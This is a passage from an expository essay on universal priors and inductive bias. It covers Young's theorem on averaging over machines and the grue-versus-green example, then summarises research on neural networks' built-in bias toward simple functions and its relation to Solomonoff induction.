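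Young's main theorem shows that averaging over machines rules out no universal prior, so it does not remove the arbitrariness of choosing one machine. One half of the theorem is simple: the average is itself a universal prior, because it gives some weight to every hypothesis on Solomonoff's list. For example, if the hyperprior gives a machine a weight of 1/4, and that machine gives a hypothesis a weight of 1/8, the average gives the hypothesis a weight of at least 1/32.

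Conversely, we can write any universal prior as an average over all universal machines, by putting almost all the weight on a close copy of that prior and adjusting for the rest. Even the grue machine's prior is such an average. No program can tell in general which machines are universal, but Young proves that including other machines in the list yields the same class of priors.

Data can shift the weights, but only between machines that assign the data different probabilities. Suppose each string records the emeralds from one mine, and t falls after the hundredth emerald in every record. Compare the grue machine, which has a one-bit program for a hundred zeros followed by ones, with a green machine that has a one-bit program for zeros forever and is otherwise the same. Both assign the same probability to any record of up to a hundred emeralds, so even a million such records leave the odds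 between them at the value set by the hyperprior. A single record of 101 green emeralds then shifts the odds toward the green machine by a factor of more than 1,000.

Before that record arrives, updating can make matters worse. If the ordinary machine gives a hundred green emeralds a probability of 1/1,024 and the other two each give them slightly more than 1/2, then ten records of a hundred green emeralds raise the odds of the grue machine against the ordinary one by a factor of about 2⁹⁰. If these are the only three machines, and the green and grue machines started with equal weight, the 101st emerald at the next mine has only about a 1/2 probability of being green.

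### The bias of neural networks

Neural networks also favour some patterns before they see any data, and researchers can measure this bias directly. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studies functions that take seven bits and return a single bit. There are 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 zeros and ones describes each function completely, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

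They used a network with ten layers, each 40 units wide. They drew its parameters at random from a bell curve, noted which function the network computed, and repeated this 100 million times. The fraction of draws that produced a given function estimates its prior probability. They measured a function's complexity, K, using Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens a string by exploiting repeated sections.

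When the bell curve had a standard deviation of 1, a function's probability was roughly proportional to 2^−K. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. Each simple function is more probable because its level's total probability is divided among fewer functions, just as c* favours uniform state-descriptions because their groups are small.

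With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still an estimated 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But complex functions so greatly outnumber simple ones that the network still mostly computed complex ones.

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one at random did no better than chance. Networks with the stronger bias towards simplicity made far fewer errors on simple targets than those with the weaker one, but both did badly on very complex targets. This experiment is better evidence that the prior matters than earlier studies, which had observed the bias but could not vary it much, so some other property of the networks might have explained their success. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard collections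 of images, networks also made more errors when their initial parameters were more widely spread.

The networks do well only if they are biased towards the target function. Every target has a grue-like counterpart with the same outputs on the 64 training inputs and the opposite outputs on the rest. Training is identical for the two, so a network that gets 90% of the test inputs right for the target gets only 10% right for its counterpart.

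The team wrote in an earlier version, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), that much more work was needed to tell whether the connections with Solomonoff induction are "superficial or profound". Sterkenburg objected to the comparison, arguing that the experiment identifies only one particular bias.

Mingard and colleagues can answer that other complexity measures gave similar results, so the finding does not depend on Lempel–Ziv. But all these measures are computable and can differ greatly from Kolmogorov complexity. For example, a short program can print a million binary digits of π, but a Lempel–Ziv compressor can barely shorten them. For strings of only 128 bits, changing the reference machine can reorder all the Kolmogorov complexities, so there is no definite universal ranking at this size for the network to approximate.

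More recent work supports the view that the bias exists and suggests further sources. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) notes that if the target is simple, a few random guesses at the parameters may be enough to find a network that fits the training data. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the standard practice of keeping a network's parameters small is already a strong prior for algorithmic simplicity.

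In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) consider statistical models with adjustable parameters and a computable prior over them. For each such model that meets certain conditions, they construct one machine that predicts almost exactly as a Bayesian using the model would. The total loss of Solomonoff's prior is therefore at most a constant above that Bayesian's, and the constant depends on the length of the model's description on the reference machine. The bound also contains a term λ log n, where n is the number of observations and λ is an effective count of parameters (half the actual number in ordinary statistical models, and unrelated to Carnap's λ). If λ is 50, going from a thousand observations to a million adds about 500 bits to this term. The result shows that Solomonoff's prior does nearly as well as the model, but it does not show the converse.

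Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2024 that networks succeed because they favor low complexity and real-world data tends to have it. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland don't dispute this, but they ask what the complexity is relative to, and why this preference should continue to suit new data. An answer based on past success is open to the argument about past problems. They apply the same reasoning to experiments that trained networks on the outputs of random programs to imitate Solomonoff's predictions. The networks did well on new inputs, but the training data alone cannot explain this, because other networks could have fitted the same data and behaved arbitrarily on new inputs. Part of the explanation must be a bias the networks had before training.
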